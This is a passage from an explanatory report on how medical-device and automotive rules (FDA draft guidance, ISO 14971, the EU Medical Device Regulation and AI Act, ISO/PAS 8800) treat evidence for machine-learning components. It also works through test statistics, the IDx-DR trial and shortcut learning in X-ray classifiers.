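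Carmakers use separate standards for faults and functional insufficiencies, but device makers cover both in one risk file. FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) repeats a 1996 statement that manufacturers should identify hazards in both normal and fault conditions. A missed pneumonia therefore belongs in the risk file even when the network runs exactly as trained. Shortcuts belong there too, because researchers have documented them in X-ray models for years and manufacturers can be expected to foresee them. ISO 14971 lets manufacturers choose how to find them.

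In June 2026 ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2, a supplement it describes as guidance on the risks specific to AI and on applying the ISO 14971 process to devices that use machine learning (ISO, 2026). The supplement does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI, so it covers the X-ray classifier but not a program that drafts the radiologist's report. Its public abstract does not mention explainability, shortcuts or methods of verification. Because the supplement is guidance, a company can conform to ISO 14971 without following any recommendation in it to look inside a network.

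### The FDA draft and its status

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance covers what a company should submit for a device that uses AI, and how to manage the device from design to withdrawal. FDA guidance isn't legally binding, even when final. The word "should" marks a recommendation, and a company may take another approach that satisfies the underlying law. Reviewers can also ask for more than the guidance lists when they need it to evaluate a particular device.

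The document was still a draft in October 2026. A year earlier, FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* had put its completion on the B-list, which covers documents the agency would publish if resources permitted. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the document has since moved to the top-priority list for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. The recommendations could therefore change, although companies already use them to anticipate what reviewers are likely to ask.

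Good explanations don't exempt software that interprets medical images from this review. American law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if it meets four conditions, including that clinicians can independently review the basis of its recommendations and that it does not analyse medical images. Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* summarises how the FDA restated these conditions in January 2026. A program that suggests an antibiotic from a patient's history may be exempt partly because its reasoning is clear. The X-ray classifier is not exempt because it analyses medical images.

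### What the FDA asks about the model's workings

The most technical part of the draft is Section IX, on how the model works and how the company developed it. FDA wants a description "sufficiently detailed to enable a competent AI practitioner to produce an equivalent model". For each model, the company should cover:

- its inputs, outputs and architecture
- its features, and how the developers selected them
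- the loss functions used for design and optimisation
- its parameters
- any processing of the data before or after they pass through the model

A second list covers training, including the optimisation method, training settings, loss curves for the different subsets of data, any pre-trained model the developers started from, and how they chose the decision threshold. Most of this is process evidence. A reviewer could learn from it, for example, that the developers started with a network trained on everyday photographs and fine-tuned it on X-rays from two hospitals, which would be a good reason to ask how well it works at other hospitals.

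Two items could be read as requests for internal evidence, and "features" is the more interesting one. In older machine learning, developers chose the features themselves, for example the width of the heart relative to the chest, and could list them. A deep network forms its own features during training, and nobody can list those without analysing its activations. But the FDA mentions features together with the process for selecting them, which fits the older meaning better. A company with a deep network could reasonably answer that the input is the whole image and that training determined the features.

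The other item is "model parameters", which normally include the weights. A company might meet the request by stating the number and arrangement of the parameters, or by supplying their values. Either would describe the network, but the draft does not ask the company to analyse what the weights do. An equivalent model may also have different weights, because training runs from different random starting points can produce networks that perform alike but differ internally. An assessor who rebuilt the model from the description therefore couldn't use the copy to check a claim about the original's activations.

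None of these recommendations calls for examining activations or weights. In an appendix on usability, the FDA notes that it may not be feasible to explain a deep network completely, "even with comprehensive information on its inputs, nodes, and weights", so users may be unable to verify a recommendation for themselves. The agency therefore asks the company to evaluate whether users understand the output and apply it correctly.

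### How the FDA expects companies to find shortcuts

In the draft, FDA warns that a model can learn shortcuts from features peculiar to a scanner, a clinic or a group of patients. One of its examples is a set of skin photographs in which a ruler lies beside the melanomas, so a model can score well by detecting rulers. The agency adds that spurious patterns are particularly hard to identify in complex models, because people may not understand the variables these models use.

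The FDA concludes from this that the value of an evaluation depends on the quality, diversity and quantity of the test data, though the same point could have been an argument for examining the network. Test data should generally come from clinical sites that supplied no development data, and the developers should have no access to the test data. The agency suggests that at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate for clinical validation. A company that uses foreign data should explain how the patients and medical practice compare with those in the United States.

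Testing a classifier at new hospitals exposes a shortcut only if the misleading pattern is absent there. A marker specific to one hospital won't appear in images from elsewhere. A shortcut based on portable scanners is harder to detect. Staff tend to use these scanners for patients too ill to go to the radiology department, so the images may be more likely to show pneumonia at every hospital in the test. A classifier that recognises the scanner would then do well at all of them.

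Subgroup analysis can reveal this. The draft recommends reporting results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, clinical site and imaging equipment, because a good overall result can hide a poor result in one subgroup. Suppose the classifier detects 96% of 900 pneumonia cases imaged on fixed scanners and 70% of 100 cases imaged on portable ones. The overall detection rate of (864 + 70) / 1,000 = 93.4% looks fine, and the company has to separate the results by scanner type to see the weakness. Comparing false alarms would also help, since a classifier that uses the scanner as a clue should raise more of them among healthy patients imaged on portable machines.

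A team can break down results only by characteristics that it recorded and thought relevant. A list of the features the network uses might reveal a dependence nobody suspected, like the pedestrian detector's reliance on shadows. A company may submit such a list, but the draft gives reviewers no criteria for judging it. The FDA encourages companies to discuss novel validation methods with it early, through its Q-Submission programme. Before spending money on an internal analysis, a developer who wants credit for it would do well to ask the FDA which shortcuts the method must be able to find, and how often.

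### Performance validation

The core of the submission is a study of how well the device performs. FDA wants the company to finalize the study protocol and the statistical plan before the study starts, and not to adjust the model based on the test results. The main results need confidence intervals, usually at 95%, and the company compares the limit of the interval with a performance goal it set in advance.

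Suppose the goal is a sensitivity above 85%, where sensitivity is the share of pneumonia cases that the classifier flags. If it flags 180 of 200 cases, the estimate is 90%, and a simple approximation puts the interval at about 86% to 94%. The lower limit exceeds the goal, so the study succeeds. If it flags 90 of 100 cases, the estimate is again 90%, but the interval starts at about 84%, so the study fails.

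The right study depends on the device's role. For software that works largely on its own, the model's standalone accuracy may matter most. For software that helps a radiologist, the main evidence is typically a reader study, in which clinicians interpret images with and without the device. A reader study can also reveal problems that no analysis of the network would find, such as radiologists who stop looking once the software has marked one spot.

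An appendix covers devices that reject poor images before they reach the model. The FDA compares two hypothetical skin analysers with the same diagnostic model. The one that rejects more images can appear more accurate because it avoids the difficult cases. The agency recommends a worst-case calculation that counts every rejected image as an error. If an X-ray device rejects 100 of 1,000 pneumonia images and detects pneumonia in 846 of the remaining 900, its sensitivity is 94% on the images it accepted and 84.6% in the worst case.

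The draft also includes an example public summary for an imaginary device that uses a convolutional network to screen for "Disease X" from recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The developers trained the network on 30,000 patients from two hospital networks and validated it on 25,000 patients from five health systems. The non-clinical tests in the summary are usability, cybersecurity, and software verification and validation, with no saliency analysis or concept probe. Since this is the FDA's example of a good summary, a manufacturer can fairly infer that reviewers do not routinely expect either.

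### Explanations for users, model cards and monitoring

The FDA treats explanations mainly as something the device shows its users. If the X-ray classifier displays a heat map over the lungs, the map is part of the user interface. The company should describe it in the submission, including whether users can switch it off, and explain it in the labelling. The FDA acknowledges that such visualisations can make a model more transparent and increase users' confidence in its output. It also warns that a badly designed or inadequately validated one could "significantly mislead users", and recommends appropriate testing.

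The draft does not define appropriate testing. Tests need to check whether radiologists understand the map and make better decisions with it, and whether the map reflects what the network computes. Researchers have found that saliency maps often fail the second check, and a map can fail it even if it passes the first. The draft emphasizes validation for the target user group, which mostly concerns the first check. A company that also wants to cite the map as evidence about the network has to do the second.

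An optional model card can summarise the device for users and the public. The FDA's example covers the architecture, accuracy, known biases and failure modes, gaps in the data, and how the company updates the model. If the company found evidence inside the model that the classifier responds to chest drains (tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung), it could list this under failure modes. The warning would help users whichever method produced it.

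After release, performance can fall because patients, scanners or clinical habits change. A monitoring plan sets out how the company will detect this and respond. Whether the FDA requires one before sale depends on the route to market:

- A 510(k) submission, for a device substantially equivalent to one already on the market, generally doesn't need a plan, with some exceptions.
- For a De Novo request, the route for new kinds of device such as IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease, a plan may be necessary to control the risks.
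- For premarket approval, the FDA may make a plan a condition of approval.

The plan can include monitoring for changes in the input data, patient demographics and accuracy. The FDA doesn't mention monitoring a network's activations, though a company could propose it as one way to detect a shift in the inputs.

### Predetermined change control plans

Companies retrain their models as new data arrive, but a significant change to a medical device can require a new submission to the FDA, which would make frequent retraining slow and expensive. A company can avoid this by including a predetermined change control plan in its original submission. Once the FDA has reviewed the plan, the company can make the changes it describes without a new submission for each one. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (final guidance, August 2025) recommends that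 a plan describe the planned changes, explain how the company will develop, validate and implement them, and assess their impact.

For the X-ray classifier, a plan might allow retraining with images from additional hospitals while the architecture and intended use stay the same. The method could require the team to test each new version on sequestered images from five hospitals, and to release it only if sensitivity does not fall overall or for any type of scanner. The impact assessment would cover, among other things, whether better results at the new hospitals might come with worse results at the old ones.

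The authorised plan determines whether a permitted retraining needs a new internal examination or only a new test. The FDA's outline calls for validation of every change but does not specifically call for an analysis of the network. The company has to repeat any performance tests the plan relies on, and if it promised to check the activations for signs of the hospitals' markers, it has to repeat that check too.

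A manufacturer that used an internal finding in its original submission has good reason to make that promise, because the finding does not carry over to the new weights. FDA already asks companies to report any difference between the version they tested and the version they release, and to assess its effect on safety and effectiveness. A company might keep internal analysis out of the plan and use it only during development, partly to avoid repeating it for every update.

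The FDA may regulate generative AI devices under a different scheme. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper that explores assessing them partly as hospitals assess clinicians, by first testing their competence and then gathering evidence from clinical use, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

### The European Medical Device Regulation

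The EU's Medical Device Regulation, most of which has applied since 2021, covers the X-ray classifier because the classifier is software with a medical purpose. The regulation does not mention machine learning. Under its Rule 11, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A pneumonia detector would probably be in class IIb or III. Every class from IIa up requires a notified body.

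Annex I of the Regulation contains the safety and performance requirements. Software must perform repeatably and reliably in its intended use. Manufacturers must develop it according to the state of the art, taking into account the development life cycle, risk management, verification and validation. The technical file must contain the verification and validation results, and a separate clinical evaluation must show that the device performs as claimed in patients. None of these provisions prescribes how to examine a neural network.

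What counts as "state of the art" can change. If most careful developers began using an internal method to check their networks for shortcuts, a notified body could ask a manufacturer why it had not done so. Current practice doesn't support asking this, because no internal method has an agreed standard of performance.

Notified bodies have tried to make their expectations about AI more uniform. IG-NB, an association of notified bodies in Germany, drew up a questionnaire on AI in medical devices, and the European association Team-NB published one in November 2024. Auditors and manufacturers can use the Team-NB questionnaire to prepare for an assessment, but it has no legal force of its own. If an auditor using it asks how the model reaches its outputs, the manufacturer has to give a convincing answer, but the notified body can refuse to certify the device only on the basis of a requirement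 in the Regulation. Because the associations revise their questionnaires, a manufacturer should ask its notified body which version it uses.

### How the AI Act applies to devices

The EU's 2024 AI Act adds requirements for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. As adopted, it treats a medical device as high-risk if AI is the device or a safety component of it, and if the device needs assessment by a notified body. The X-ray classifier meets both conditions. MDCG 2025-6, a non-binding guidance document that the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and AI Board issued together in June 2025, explains how the Act applies alongside the Medical Device Regulation. A device's class under the Regulation helps determine whether it is high-risk under the Act, but being high-risk does not raise its class. The manufacturer can keep a single technical file and go through a single assessment, in which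 the notified body also checks the AI Act's requirements.

These requirements do not yet apply to devices. The Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the starting date for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved it to 2 August 2028.

The way the Act covers devices may change as well. Annex I lists product laws in two sections. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products under the laws in Section A, which included the Medical Device Regulation when legislators adopted the Act. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving that Regulation to Section B, where the requirements take effect only through later rules for those products. If that happens, the provisions described below would no longer bind device makers directly, so a manufacturer planning for 2028 needs to check which section the Regulation is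 in by then.

Vehicle type-approval law is already in Section B, so the high-risk requirements do not apply directly to cars. The Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes future type-approval rules for AI safety components.

### Articles 13 and 15 and the technical documentation

Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the deployer, which for the X-ray classifier is usually the hospital, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, the known circumstances that could create risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

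Those two words weaken the last item considerably. The instructions must describe heat maps if the classifier produces them, but if it produces only a score, the manufacturer can argue that there is nothing to describe and that the hospital can interpret the score from the stated error rates. The Act doesn't define how much transparency is enough, and a notified body might disagree with the manufacturer where doctors have to act on a score without any sign of what prompted it.

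Article 15 requires appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The manufacturer must state the accuracy figures and the metrics used in the instructions. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the manufacturer must address attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs altered to deceive the model. Tests can show most of this. A mathematical proof of robustness would be relevant internal evidence, but Article 15 does not require one.

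Annex IV, on technical documentation, comes closer to requiring an account of the network's internals. The file must describe the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices, what the system is designed to optimise, and "the relevance of the different parameters". If "parameters" means weights, the manufacturer would have to explain the role of millions of numbers, which nobody can do for a modern network. A more practical reading is the main settings and variables in the design, such as the decision threshold or the patient's age if the model uses it. The manufacturer can describe those from its development records.

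The same annex requires information about the training data, the validation and testing procedures, the metrics, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. It also requires an assessment of the technical measures that help deployers interpret the output. A saliency map could be one such measure. It would then help the hospital interpret the output, much as under the FDA draft, and would not have to serve as evidence that the network is safe.

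### Access to the trained model

Point 4.5 of Annex VII is the strongest provision on internal evidence. It gives a notified body access to the training and trained models of an AI system, including the relevant parameters, which here clearly include the weights. Annex VII sets out a procedure for other high-risk systems, but Article 43 of the Act extends point 4.5 to products such as medical devices.

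The notified body can ask for access to the model only if it needs access to assess conformity and all other reasonable means have been exhausted and proved insufficient. It first examines the technical documentation and, where its task requires it, the training, validation and test data. If it still has doubts, it can demand further evidence or tests from the manufacturer, and if the manufacturer's tests don't satisfy it, it carries out its own. The notified body must give reasons for its request for access, and intellectual property and trade secret laws still apply.

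Suppose a notified body suspects that the X-ray classifier responds to portable scanners. It can inspect the data for an imbalance, ask for results by scanner type, and run its own images through the device. These steps will usually settle the question, in which case point 4.5 does not apply. If the results are still ambiguous because too few healthy patients had portable scans, the notified body has a reasonable case for examining the model, although it could first ask the manufacturer to collect more images.

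A manufacturer can make that moment come sooner by relying on internal evidence. If its main argument against the scanner shortcut is an analysis of activations, a notified body cannot reproduce the analysis without the weights. The notified body would not automatically get access, because performance tests might still answer the underlying question. But the manufacturer would be in a weak position if it cited evidence from inside the network and refused to let the assessor examine the network. It could avoid the dispute by offering supervised access on its own computers from the start.

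Point 4.5 provides access but does not prescribe a method of analysis. A notified body that has the weights must therefore choose one, and its finding will be only as reliable as that method. The provision also does not require the manufacturer to have analysed the network beforehand.

The Act also allows planned changes to systems that keep learning after release. A change does not count as a substantial modification, and needs no new conformity assessment under the Act, if the manufacturer specified it in advance and the notified body assessed it as part of the original documentation. As with the American change control plans, an internal check becomes part of an update only if the manufacturer wrote it into the documentation or the notified body insisted on it.

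The table lists what each document asks for. "None" means the document asks for no internal evidence, but a manufacturer may still submit some.

| Document | Legal force | Behavioural evidence asked for | Internal evidence asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | Voluntary standard, recognised by the FDA | Checks that each risk control works | None |
| ISO/TS 24971-2 | Guidance on applying ISO 14971 | No binding additions | No binding additions |
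| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices | Non-binding draft | Tests on independent data, subgroup results, and reader studies where clinicians use the output | A description of the architecture, features and parameters, but no analysis of activations or weights; validation of any explanation shown to users |
| FDA guidance on change control plans | Final but non-binding | Validation of each planned change | None, unless the company's plan includes it |
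| Medical Device Regulation | Binding law | Software verification and validation, and a clinical evaluation | None |
| Notified bodies' questionnaire | Audit aid without legal force | Answers that support conformity with the Regulation | No power to add a requirement |
| MDCG 2025-6 | Non-binding guidance | No binding additions | No binding additions |
| AI Act, as adopted and with the new dates | Binding law, applying to high-risk devices from 2 August 2028 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity results, with signed test reports | A description of the system's logic and the relevance of its parameters; access to the trained model as a last resort |

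## Test the model's behaviour and work out what the tests prove

Car and medical device manufacturers have to base most of their safety argument on behavioural tests. Engineers therefore need to work out what a good test result proves, starting with whether the test measured what the safety requirement specifies.

### A stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for BSI, applies the specification to a stop-sign detector for a self-driving car and lists many of the specification's requirements. One is that verification must show that the system meets its safety requirements and also give "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties". This demand, which ISO 26262 makes of ordinary software and which could cover shortcuts, therefore applies directly to learned components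 too.

The vehicle's safety analysis gives the detector three requirements:

- It must detect stop signs on the planned path, in the right place, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The wording on false detections is ambiguous. It could mean that at least 99% of frames without a sign must have no false detections, or that the network must never report a non-existent sign with more than 99% confidence. If 1% of frames may contain a false detection, a network processing 30 frames per second could report a false sign about every three seconds, and downstream software would have to filter these out before the car braked. The team has to decide which meaning applies before it can write a pass/fail criterion.

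Hawkins then combines the three requirements into a single score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. The network must meet this minimum as six features of the surroundings vary: rain, fog, glare angle, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden, and damage to the sign.

### What a score of 0.90 implies

A detector gives each box it draws a confidence value, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a box counts as a detection. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more of the real signs (higher recall) but reports more false ones (lower precision). Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of these areas over the classes of sign, so for stop signs alone it equals the average precision.

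Suppose a detector finds the stop sign in 90% of the test frames with no false detections, and misses it in the other 10% at every threshold. Precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.9, and nothing beyond that point adds to the area under the precision-recall curve, so the mAP is 0.9 × 1 = 0.90. The detector passes, even though it finds the sign in only 90% of frames and the safety requirement is 95%.

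Raising the limit to 0.95 wouldn't guarantee 95% recall at the threshold the car uses. An area of 0.95 guarantees only that the detector can reach 95% recall at some threshold, and the developer may have set the car's fixed threshold higher to avoid false alarms.

The score is also a poor check on position. It counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true box enough, where overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a sign 80 metres away is 20 by 20 pixels in the image, and the detector draws a box of 21 by 21 pixels around it. The overlap is 400/441 = 0.91, which most developers would consider excellent. But a car that estimates distance from the size of the box would put the sign at 80 × 20/21 = 76.2 metres. The error of 3.8 metres is three times what the requirement permits.

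Hawkins recognises that the developer has to justify the 0.90 threshold and show how overlap in pixels relates to distance in metres. A simpler solution is to compare candidate networks using mAP and test the three original requirements separately, at the threshold the car will use.

### The test data and the reused network

The example uses about 52,000 images of German road signs in 43 classes. The car will drive in Britain, so the team removes signs that do not exist there. Rain, fog and glare each have four settings, and ambient light, obscuration and damage each have three, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations before the team removes impossible ones. The data requirements include samples of every viable combination, but the average class has only about 1,200 images.

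To fill gaps, the team uses simple mathematical models to create images of fog, and generative AI to create images of glare and rain. Testing on these images shows how well the detector performs in artificial weather, but someone still has to show that artificial weather affects the network as real weather does. Testing every pair of conditions would take far fewer images than testing every combination, but it could miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. One of Hawkins's hard cases, a partly hidden sign in fog and low light, combines three conditions.

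The team trains many candidate networks and chooses among those that pass on its internal test data. This selection inflates the winner's score. Suppose 20 candidates each have a true detection rate of 94%, and the team tests each on 1,000 independent frames. Chance typically moves a score by about 0.75 percentage points. If these errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 95.4% on average. The team would then choose a network that appears to meet the 95% requirement but doesn't.

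People outside the development team create a separate dataset for the final verification, which removes this inflation. Gaps that both datasets share will remain. If neither group photographed signs in snow, the two sets of results will agree, but the model will not have been tested on signs in snow.

In an analysis with DeepCert, a tool that combines testing with mathematical proof, the chosen network kept its mAP of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5. This level is a setting in the haze model, so the developer has to relate it to real visibility before anyone can decide whether the car may drive in a given fog. Hawkins also aims to match a competent human driver in fog, which the haze result can't establish unless someone measures how well people see the same signs. If the network falls short in thick fog, the designers may have to restrict the conditions in which the car operates.

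The example's weakest step is a claim about the network's weights. To save time, the team starts from a network developed for an autonomous truck, arguing that the two vehicles meet similar scenes and so the old weights are close to those the car needs. The example includes no test of this claim. A truck's camera sits higher than a car's, so signs appear at different angles and against different backgrounds, and the old network may have learned to use those backgrounds. A developer could drop the claim and rely on the final tests, which cover the finished network whatever its origin, but any behaviour left over from the truck network that the test images do not expose would remain. Comparing the network with one trained from scratch, in behaviour or in activations, would give the claim some support.

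### How many frames a claim needs

A detector that misses nothing in a test may still have a miss rate above zero. If it misses a fraction *p* of all frames, it has a probability of (1 − *p*)^*n* of getting through *n* independent frames without a miss. When that probability is 5% or less, a perfect result lets the tester rule out a miss rate of *p* or more with 95% confidence. The number of frames needed is therefore

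*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a miss rate of 5%, this is −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, which rounds up to 59 frames. For small rates the answer is close to 3/*p*, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 frames, and 1 in a million takes about 3 million. Each miss raises the number, so ruling out a 5% miss rate takes 93 frames if one of them is a miss.

The team needs only 59 frames to test the 95% requirement once, but testing it in each of the 1,728 combinations of conditions takes 101,952 frames of stop signs. That is nearly twice the number of images in the German dataset for all 43 classes.

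The formula assumes that the frames are a random sample of those the car will meet. Thirty thousand frames processed without error in Arizona in June would not support a claim about Scotland in January. The formula also assumes that the frames are independent, which video frames rarely are.

### Repeated frames of the same sign

As a car approaches a stop sign, its camera records the sign many times. If a branch hides the sign in one frame, it probably hides it in the next. Statisticians correct for such repetition with the design effect, the factor by which correlation reduces the effective size of a sample:

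design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of frames per sign, and *ρ* is the correlation between the results for two frames of the same sign. With 30 frames per sign and an assumed correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.8 = 24.2. The 30 frames then provide about as much information as 1.24 independent frames.

The table applies this correction to the frame counts above. The correction gives the right scale but is approximate, because the design effect describes the precision of an average, not the chance of a perfect score.

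| Miss rate to rule out | Independent frames without a miss | Different signs needed, with 30 frames of each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 48 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 24,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | About 2.4 million |

The assurance case for the pedestrian detector in the first section cited a detection rate of 97% on 20,000 frames. If those frames were independent, the 95% interval would run from 96.8% to 97.2%. With a design effect of 24.2, they give as much information as 826 independent frames, and the interval widens to between 95.8% and 98.2%. The lower end is still above the claimed 95%, but by 0.8 percentage points instead of 1.8. A developer should therefore report the number of different people, signs or patients in a test as well as the number of images.

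### From missed frames to crashes

Correlation between a detector's misses also affects how dangerous they are. Suppose one detector misses a random 5% of the frames of every stop sign, and another detects 19 out of 20 signs in every frame but never detects the other one. Both detect signs in 95% of frames. The car with the first detector will almost always stop, because a sign missed in one frame will probably be detected in the next, while the car with the second will drive past one stop sign in 20.

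Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, build a safety argument around patterns of perception errors. They note that published safety cases make claims about the whole vehicle, such as a maximum number of crashes per million miles, and about the network, such as the share of traffic lights it identifies, without explaining how one affects the other. Their template starts with a hazardous situation, such as waiting to turn left across traffic, and identifies the error patterns that would make the car act dangerously, such as missing a nearby vehicle in at least 30% of the frames. It then sets upper limits on how often the situation occurs, how often the pattern occurs in that situation, and how often a crash follows.

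Suppose, using invented figures, that a car passes 500 stop signs per 1,000 miles, misses one in 10,000 for the entire approach, and crashes after one in 50 of those misses. The expected number of crashes is 500 × 0.0001 × 0.02 = 0.001 per 1,000 miles, or one per million miles. A tester therefore needs to measure misses over entire approaches rather than single frames. The calculation covers only the dangerous patterns that engineers thought of, so the template also requires evidence that the list of patterns is complete.

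Designers can reduce the testing needed by using several sensors. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In a simplified example, the car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of three sensors detect her. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss none, one and two pedestrians respectively. A standard Bayesian estimate adds one to the misses and two to the encounters, giving estimated miss rates of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that two or more miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 in 100,000.

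To reach the same estimate by testing the complete car as a black box, the company would need about 100,000 successful stops without a failure. Werling and colleagues call this burden the "approval trap". Their figure is an average estimate, and the 95% confidence formula gives about 270,000 stops. The reduction in testing depends entirely on the sensors failing independently. If fog blinds all three in one encounter out of 1,000, the car fails at least that often, which is about 90 times the calculated rate. A test of 1,000 encounters could easily include no such fog. The method uses knowledge of how the car's components fit together, but it doesn't require looking inside a neural network.

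### A clinical trial of IDx-DR

IDx-DR checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, and reports a result without a doctor interpreting the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested it on people with diabetes who had no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, enrolling 900 at 10 American primary care practices between January and July 2017.

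The trial's design guarded against several biases that can make a product look better than it is. The company locked the software before the trial, and an outside firm prevented the company from accessing the software or the results. Staff at the practices, none of whom had photographed eyes before, took the photographs after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images and scans of the same patients' retinas. Three specialists at an independent reading centre graded the photographs without knowing the software's result.

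Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease. The software flagged 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5%. The statistical model the team had specified in advance estimated sensitivity at 87.2% and, after correcting for the deliberate recruitment of higher-risk patients, specificity at 90.7%.

Both estimates exceeded the trial's targets of 85% and 82.5%, but formally the trial only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity began at 81.8%, so the result doesn't show with 95% confidence that the software detects at least 85% of cases. Another 33 people received no result because their images were too poor, and 10 of them had the disease. Counting those 10 as misses, as in the worst-case calculation the FDA now recommends, gives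 a sensitivity of 173/208, or 83.2%. However, the instructions tell clinicians to retest or refer such patients, so the device does not report them as disease-free.

An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity in a laboratory study. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to less experienced photographers, a less selective group of patients and a stricter reference standard. That standard used wide, three-dimensional photographs, which revealed disease that the software's images could not show. A drop between laboratory and clinic is therefore not in itself evidence of a shortcut.

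The FDA authorised the device on 11 April 2018, three months after the date on FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR*. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, which reproduces the agency's summary, includes the special controls that now apply to devices of this type. They cover hazard analysis, a full description of the algorithms, clinical testing under realistic conditions, and user training. One of them addresses the medical equivalent of repeated frames, requiring that the analysis not treat several samples from one patient as independent without good reason.

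### Separate detectors for each kind of lesion

IDx-DR is easier to interpret than most networks because its developers divided the task. Separate detectors look for the lesions that doctors use to diagnose the disease: tiny bulges in blood vessels, bleeding, and fatty deposits. Most of the detectors are neural networks trained on small patches of retinal images. Another algorithm combines their outputs into the final result. An engineer can check each detector against lesions that specialists have marked, which is impossible with a network that goes straight from photograph to diagnosis.

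The FDA's summary notes that the device can analyse the disease features that matter to a retina specialist, and says the company will make future improvements within this medically relevant framework. This suggests that reviewers valued the design. But they also had a clinical trial to judge the device by, and none of the special controls requires separate lesion detectors.

The design of the detectors also helped to explain a result from the trial. The software cleared healthy people over 65 more reliably than younger ones. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest that a membrane in younger eyes reflects more light and that the software can mistake the reflection for fatty deposits. This is a plausible cause that the developers could investigate.

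They also argue that these lesions look the same in patients of every race, so detectors that rely on them should carry less risk of racial bias. The trial found no significant effect of race on sensitivity, but only 12 of the 819 people were Asian. If they had the disease at the average rate, the software's sensitivity for Asian patients was measured on about three cases.

### Small groups

Take again the pneumonia classifier that flags 180 of 200 cases, and suppose it flags 18 of 20 in one subgroup. The rate is 90% both times. For small groups, the simple approximation that gave the earlier interval of 86% to 94% is unreliable, and statisticians often prefer Wilson's formula. With *r* for the observed rate, *n* for the number of cases and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

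[*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The overall interval runs from about 85% to 93%, and the subgroup's from 70% to 97%. The device could be missing nearly a third of the subgroup's cases, so finding no significant difference between the groups doesn't show that it works equally well in both. To measure ten subgroups as precisely as the whole, a manufacturer needs 2,000 patients with the disease. At the rate of disease in the IDx-DR trial, that means enrolling more than 8,000 people.

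Even main results can rest on small numbers. According to Innolitics, the study behind the 2022 FDA clearance of AEYE-DS, a competing product, found a sensitivity of 92.98%, with an interval from 83.30% to 97.24%. Those figures are consistent with 53 detections in 57 cases. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, August 2026) reports three prospective studies that compared the product with experts at a reading centre, with more than 1,200 patients in all. Testing on new patients against outside experts is a stronger kind of test than reusing development data. But this is not an independent validation, because the authors' affiliations include the manufacturer, AEYE Health.

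A change of camera can also require new evidence. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes another prospective study, which the maker of IDx-DR ran at eight primary care practices in 2023 when it paired an improved version of the system with a cheaper handheld camera. The new camera takes one image of each eye instead of two and covers less of the retina.

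### Pneumonia models at new hospitals

*CheXNet* (2017) reported a network that detected pneumonia better than the average radiologist on 420 chest X-rays. Zech and colleagues tested such models on three separate collections of X-rays in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018). In three of five comparisons, the models did better on X-rays from the hospitals that had supplied their training data than on X-rays from elsewhere. The researchers concluded that tests at the training hospitals may overstate how well a model will work in practice.

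*Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) gives the result as three out of three, counting only models trained on a single collection. It also describes a worse failure, in which a model's accuracy at detecting COVID-19 in CT scans fell from 87.68% to 56.16% on a different dataset. That was the only external validation found in the paper's review.

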